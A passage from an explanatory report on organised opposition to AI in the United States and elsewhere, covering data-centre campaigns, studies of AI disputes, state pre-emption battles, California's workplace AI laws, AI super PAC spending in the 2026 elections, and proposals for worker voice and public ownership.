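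Very few opponents take part in campaigns or protests. In a joint report, three campaign groups counted 268 local groups organising against data centres on Facebook and said that more than 360,000 Americans had mobilised, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). If 61% of adult citizens oppose a local data centre, there are around 150 million opponents, and the campaigners' figure is about one in 400 of them. Joining a Facebook group takes little effort, and the same person may belong to several. Far fewer people have attended a hearing. The marches for a pause in AI development have drawn a few hundred people in a region of several million.

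People can worry about AI without ranking it highly, and a survey that asks only about AI does not show how they weigh it against other problems. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting any answers, hardly anybody said AI. Far more people named the economy, immigration or the government. Prices and rents affect people every week, and most people could not yet name anything they had lost to AI.

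Data-centre campaigns avoid this problem because residents have a great deal at stake in one decision. Suppose a homeowner thinks a data centre would lower the value of her house by $20,000, and that one more speaker at the hearing would raise the chance of a refusal by one in a thousand. Speaking is then worth $20 to her. Suppose she also expects AI to cost her $20,000 in lost pay, and that joining a national march would raise the chance of a freeze by one in ten million. Marching is then worth a fifth of a cent to her. She might still go because she cares about other people, but nobody can persuade her that she is protecting her own income.

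Data-centre campaigns also have a target that is easier to pressure. Council members live in the town, have to sit through the hearing and may face the speakers again at the next election, while nobody can vote out the head of an AI company. The council can also stop the project with a single vote, whereas a freeze on AI development needs several companies to agree, and probably several governments. Opponents of a data centre can find out from a public notice when to turn up and what to ask for. The marchers in San Francisco had to choose an address themselves, and the person there could truthfully say that the decision was not his alone.

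Concentrated harm cannot explain all of the opposition. Only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026). Some of the others may live near a proposed site or fear that one will be proposed nearby. Most probably object because of the news, their electricity bills or a general dislike of the technology companies. Mandela Barnes, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, said data centres felt like "some sort of physical manifestation of everything we have ever been worried about". People may find it easier to object to a building than to an algorithm. Distant opponents rarely attend hearings, but they vote for governors and state legislators, who can impose a statewide moratorium.

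### One coalition or several

The walkout tried to bring these causes together. Irreplaceable listed 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, the Women's March, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI and had helped write the report on data-centre groups. Irreplaceable's slogan covers nearly all of their causes: "We will not give up our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives".

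A freeze suits such a coalition because each partner can support it for its own reasons. Nurses may hope to stop software from replacing their judgement, climate groups want fewer power stations, and groups that fear extinction want time to make AI safe. The extinction groups have arguments and money but few members, while local campaigns have members and have beaten large companies. The two need each other, and they can work together as long as they don't have to agree on which danger is worst.

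The coalition would run into difficulty when someone offered it less than a freeze. Stop the AI Race would let people keep using existing models, but these are already used to reject job applicants and watch the streets, so its version of a pause would do little for the students in Florida. A data-centre developer could promise clean power and pay for the grid, which might satisfy a climate group but would make no difference to the risk of extinction. An employer could offer severance pay. Each of these is a real concession to one partner, so a company could divide the coalition by satisfying one partner before the others.

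The partners could prepare for this by agreeing on what they would accept together. They could also keep their campaigns separate and support one another on particular votes, as environmental, conservation and homeowners' groups in Virginia have done since 2023 through the Data Center Reform Coalition. Because the coalition works only on data centres, its 41 member organisations can disagree about other issues, including AI, without breaking it up.

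Taking on more causes can also narrow the range of people who join. Most of the walkout's partners belong to the American left, and one of them, Schools Drop ICE, campaigns against the immigration authorities. Local data-centre campaigns have won partly because Republicans joined them, so developers could not dismiss the objections as partisan. A Republican in rural Indiana who spoke at a hearing about noise and well water may not want to march with the Sunrise Movement, and the council that listened to him might listen less carefully if he did. National organisers can offer local groups lawyers, money and publicity, but they would have to do so without making opposition to a data centre look partisan.

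## Pressure from below and rules from above, 2025 to 2026

A town council that refuses a data centre cannot stop a rival company from training the same AI model in another country. Many of the people most worried about advanced AI therefore think governments must act first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI system far more capable than humans to kill everyone, whoever builds it. On that view, a strike or boycott that stopped four companies out of five would not prevent the disaster. They want a treaty under which governments would monitor the most powerful AI chips and halt further AI development everywhere.

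The argument also applies to the competitive pressure to automate that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Only a rule that binds every company and country keeps caution from being a competitive disadvantage, and only states can inspect, fine and prosecute those who break it. But somebody has to make governments want such a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves asked people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others will do the same.

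Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, explains why governments may not want one. She draws on international political economy, the study of how states and large companies share power. Susan Strange, a leading scholar in the field, argued that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman later described how the United States used its dominance of the internet for surveillance instead of working with other states to regulate it. Reis thinks the United States and China have similar reasons to favour their AI companies, because these companies make the two countries stronger abroad.

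She therefore looks to the researchers and engineers who build AI. They are scarce, can change jobs easily, and influence what their employers make. She proposes working with them to design tools and discussions that would help them consider which states their work serves and how they might resist from inside.

Reis comes close to saying that contestation must lead, but writes only that pressure from AI workers "can and should complement" governance. To make the stronger claim, she would have to show that workers can restrain a company without the law's help, and the record since Google withdrew from Project Maven is discouraging. Google employees also opposed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, but the contract bars the company from withdrawing its services.

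### What happened in 43 disputes over AI

The third position is that rules and resistance need each other. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for it in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 disputes. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike". They added cases from the press and two earlier collections, then removed duplicates, which left 87 candidates. A case qualified only if identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, which ruled out manifestos and general complaints online. They stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything new from them.

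One researcher coded every case for who objected, to what, by what means and with what result. Two others each checked half the cases. They disagreed with the first coder on 12, mostly because they found further evidence, and the three settled the differences together.

People harmed by a system usually complained or sued afterwards. Public-interest groups helped them, or acted for people too scattered to organise. Unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before any harm occurred. Their demands ranged from a corrected exam grade to a ban on facial recognition. Pi and colleagues also count regulators as contesters "from below" when the law gives them little power over a company. Regulators were involved in 12 of the 43 disputes.

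Organisations resisted in six main ways, often using several at once.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity | A tribunal made the airline compensate the customer |
| Deny or play down harm | An American eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing a complaint about its chatbot | The charity shut the chatbot down |
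| Restrict who can complain, or where | Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York firm | A court disagreed |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" | The government dropped the algorithm within days |
| Withhold information | Idaho called its formula for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret | Claimants sued over fair procedure and won a settlement |
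| Concede slowly or in part | Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring warehouse staff | Amazon continued the monitoring during the appeal |

Pi and colleagues give no overall success rate, but in their table of cases 30 of the 43 disputes led to some concrete change. Another seven were still open, and six had produced a symbolic result or none. Organisations abandoned a system or project in 16 cases but paid compensation or restored what people had lost in only seven, so redress for the people harmed seems harder to win than the removal of a system.

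The figure of 30 does not mean that such disputes have a 70% chance of winning. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, and one of their two source collections was a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, so it contains many abandoned algorithms. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe three of the 30 as unresolved or barely changed. Without those three, the share falls to 63%.

Across the cases, organisations backed down fastest when the harm was obvious, it was clear who was responsible and an alternative was ready. In August 2020, for example, the British exam algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades. When students protested, the government could use the grades their teachers had already given them.

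Disabled residents of Idaho sued in 2012 after the state cut their care budgets. When officials refused to reveal the formula used to set the budgets, the claimants argued that nobody could fairly challenge a decision without knowing how the state had made it. In 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. It had not done so by March 2025, when a court held the responsible department in contempt and appointed an official to supervise it. The replacement was still incomplete in 2026.

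The claimants in Idaho needed a court and had to keep returning to it. European regulators fined Clearview AI for collecting people's photographs, but the company has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the European Union. Authors sued Anthropic in an American court over pirated books in its training data, and the company agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated copies. A hunger strike against Anthropic and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew plenty of publicity, but they had no court or regulator to enforce their demands, and neither produced a concrete result.

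This supports the view that pressure and law work best together, but the study includes only disputes. If a well-designed law prevented a harm, there would be nothing to dispute, so the law's success would not appear in the study.

### Who decides whether states can regulate

In the United States, much of the argument has been about whether the states or the federal government may regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors supported such federal pre-emption, where national law overrides state law, and Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

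The vote was only partly a popular victory over the industry. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians had campaigned against the ban, but some of its most effective opponents held office. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their own powers. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, agreed a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it within two days amid protests from campaigners. Without her the ban had little chance, and Cruz himself voted to remove it, so fewer senators opposed the idea than the 99 votes suggest. Campaigners probably helped to change Blackburn's mind, but governors of her own party also opposed the ban.

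They soon had to fight pre-emption again. In November 2025 Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass it, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

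Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits gave the state a good reason to rewrite the law, though there may have been others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns against pre-emption, said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Connecticut, by contrast, the governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

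In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a national AI law that would override state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After the November elections, Trahan proposed overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

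Opposition to pre-emption crosses party lines. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave fraud, fake images and children's safety to the states, and give Washington the catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small firms, and may drive some services out of a state altogether. By dividing responsibility this way, Fiefia accepts part of the governance-first argument. A state can hardly protect itself from a dangerous model built elsewhere, even if it can protect a worker from a bad algorithm.

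### California's law on automated dismissals

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

From July 2027, employers in the state may not discipline or dismiss anyone based solely on an automated system. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person must check its result against other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If that evidence does not support the result, the employer cannot use the result. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied on the system, and the worker can ask for a description of the personal data involved.

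Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill with the same name in 2025. That version also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, protected independent contractors and usually required notice before an employer used a system, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). In his veto message, Newsom objected to requiring notices even from businesses that used harmless tools. The unions returned with a bill that mostly required notice after a system was used.

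This sequence is better evidence of influence than most campaigns have. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory, and without the federation there would have been no bill to sign. But the governor decided how much of it became law, and he had his own reasons to sign. The day before, Trump had announced an agreement with AI companies, using his preferred term "super intelligence". Newsom's statement, reproduced in *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), began, "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House".

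The law does not stop an employer from dismissing people because a machine can do their work. But a companion law, which the federation also sponsored, requires notices of mass layoffs from January 2027 to state whether automation was a substantial cause, which tasks the employer is automating and with what kind of technology. The state will publish summaries, which could make it much easier for unions to show that AI caused layoffs. However, employers will be reporting on themselves, and neither law helps graduates who have not been hired. California's layoff rules also generally apply only when 50 or more people lose their jobs at once, so they would not have covered the 45 staff at Commonwealth Bank.

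### The White House accord and the risk of absorption

Trump's agreement has no legal force. Maxwell's *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that he called it "morally binding". TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia accepted responsibility for the safety of their own AI. The agreement calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Companies would risk embarrassment by ignoring it, whereas employers in California will owe a legal duty to the individual worker under the dismissal law.

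Advocates of regulation had been asking for outside audits, so the accord could count as a concession. It could also be absorption, in which companies adopt their critics' demand in a form that leaves the companies in control. If voters believe that auditors are now watching the industry, they may press less hard for a law. But a company that has publicly accepted audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unreasonable. A fair test of whether a company has made a real concession is whether it supports letting someone else choose the auditor, publish the findings and impose a penalty.

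Companies can also adopt their critics' language. Joseph Gelfer, a sustainability strategist writing for the left-wing website ZNetwork (2026), notes that Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. A year later Amodei suggested that automating most of a job might expand the rest of it. Gelfer thinks hostile polls explain the change. They may have contributed, but Amodei could also have changed his mind because that year's payroll data showed no widespread job loss.

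Gelfer is more convincing on ownership, arguing that people who agree on the phrase "sharing AI's gains with the public" can still disagree about almost everything that would have to go into a law. Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Donald Trump have all reportedly shown interest in the idea, but one of them might mean a bonus in December and another the transfer of company shares.

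### Industry money and the 2026 elections

Companies and investors began organising against regulation well before most workers had organised for it. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network supports light federal regulation that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A few donors with a lot at stake could pay for the whole effort, as Olson would have predicted.

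Public First, the network's main opponent, supports stricter rules and was also financed partly from inside the industry. It received $1 million from Amodei. His company, Anthropic, gave millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Amodei and his colleagues may well believe in regulation, and the money allowed its supporters to compete. It also gives one AI company unusual influence over which rules those supporters ask for.

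The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had punished a legislator, which might frighten others, but the nomination had not gone to an opponent of regulation.

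Brockman abandoned a second planned donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Employees have had much less success against military contracts. A donation is easier to stop because cancelling it costs the company no revenue and breaks no agreement.

Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Its largest late spending was the $4.8 million that groups linked to the network spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

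By NDTV Profit's count, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress won, as did 10 of Public First's 17. Most of Leading the Future's winners would have won anyway, so its win rate overstates its influence. Public First outspent Leading the Future, by $63 million to at least $54 million. A tracker that Stan cites gives a lower total for all AI super PACs, $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate races.

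Supporters of regulation said the election results proved that voters had turned on the industry. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies or data centres. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Even Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler that the issue had plainly hurt her party (*Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

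The results cannot show how much it hurt. Voters usually turn against the president's party in midterm elections, and most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had backed them. That suggests a general swing against Republicans mattered more than either network. Ballot measures are better evidence because voters decide a single question. Voters approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 such votes that day, by Stan's count.

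Some people who challenged AI from outside Congress have now won seats in it. William Lawrence won in Michigan after campaigning against local data centres and for a pause in AI development. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, also won. They will still struggle to pass a federal law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Either obstacle would be enough for the industry to defeat a bill backed by Leading the Future's opponents.

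Leading the Future's money may not buy loyalty from the candidates it supports. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

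### Giving people a say before a dispute begins

Several proposals would give workers and citizens a regular part in decisions about AI, so that they would not have to campaign each time. The oldest is sector-wide bargaining, in which unions and employers agree terms for a whole industry. In France such agreements cover nearly all employees, although only about one in ten belongs to a union. An AI clause negotiated this way would cover staff at small firms and stop one employer from undercutting another by automating faster. But it would not bind competitors abroad, and large firms might accept terms that smaller rivals could not afford.

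A works council operates inside a single workplace. German employees can elect one wherever at least five people work, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system has also been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense. A council could have asked Commonwealth Bank for its call figures before the redundancies rather than after. But German councils cannot call strikes, and they have much less say over whether jobs should exist than over how employers supervise workers.

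Workers can also sit on company boards. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied a German reform that ended this right in stock corporations founded after August 1994. Companies that kept worker directors invested more in equipment and buildings than those without them, but did not pay noticeably higher wages. These results weaken both the fear that worker directors would block new machines and the expectation that they would redistribute profits.

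IPPR, a left-leaning British think tank, has tried to reach people whom unions do not. Its *Strike while AI is hot* proposes requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and to consult, or even negotiate with, staff about it. It also proposes a "worker support levy", a shared fund in which every worker would be enrolled automatically. Each worker would have a digital wallet, which they would keep when they changed jobs, and could spend part of the fund on union membership, legal help or training from approved organisations.

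Automatic enrolment would reduce the free-rider problem, because the money would no longer depend on each worker's decision to pay dues. But the problem could return when workers choose how to spend the money, because a training course benefits the person who takes it, whereas union membership also benefits colleagues who spent their money on courses. If most people chose training, the levy would help them adapt to employers' decisions about AI without giving them more influence over those decisions.

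All of these rights depend on having or seeking a job, but public ownership of AI companies would not. In May 2026 Newsom ordered California officials to explore what he called universal basic capital, and Sanders has proposed a tax on AI and a stake for workers in the businesses that use it.

The income might be small at first. If a public fund owned 10% of American AI companies worth a combined $5 trillion, its shares would be worth $500 billion. At 3% a year, they would yield $15 billion, or about $44 for each American. The votes attached to the shares could matter more, because a holder of 10% can question directors and help to remove them. But officials would cast those votes, and citizens would have only as much control over those officials as over the rest of the government. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by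 about half to save money.

### The objection that resistance makes everyone else wait

Opponents of these measures say that organised groups protect their own positions while other people wait for cheaper goods and better medicine. If driverless lorries turned out to be safer than human drivers, for example, a union that kept them off the roads for five years would save its members' jobs, but some people would die in crashes that driverless lorries would have avoided. Those people would never know they had an interest in the dispute, so nobody would organise on their behalf.

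The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. It also leaves out any harm those laws would prevent.

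One dispute that Pi and colleagues studied gives the objection firmer support. New Zealand's health service used a scoring tool that moved some patients up the waiting list for surgery partly because of their ethnicity, to correct long-standing inequalities. Critics called the tool discriminatory. A review found it ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it in 2024. If the review was right, public pressure had protected patients who were already better served.

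Other disputes in the same study had the opposite effect. British students got rid of an algorithm that had treated pupils at state schools worst, and disabled people in Idaho challenged cuts that officials would not explain. Both systems were already in use and might have stayed in use without organised objections. Resistance can delay a benefit or end a harm, depending on the system, and the organisation that runs the system is seldom the best judge of which it will do.

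Many current demands would not delay AI by much. A Californian manager will have to check a dismissal before making it, but can still use the software. The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 applies only to developers who use an enormous amount of computing power to train a model, so it should not burden small firms. The objection applies much more to bans and freezes than to rules about notice, review or compensation.

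Compensation of the kind West Coast longshoremen negotiated in 1960 would most directly address workers' loss of economic power to AI. California Governor Gavin Newsom's order of May 2026 told officials to explore standards for severance pay, but the layoffs law he signed in September requires only that employers give more detailed notice of layoffs.
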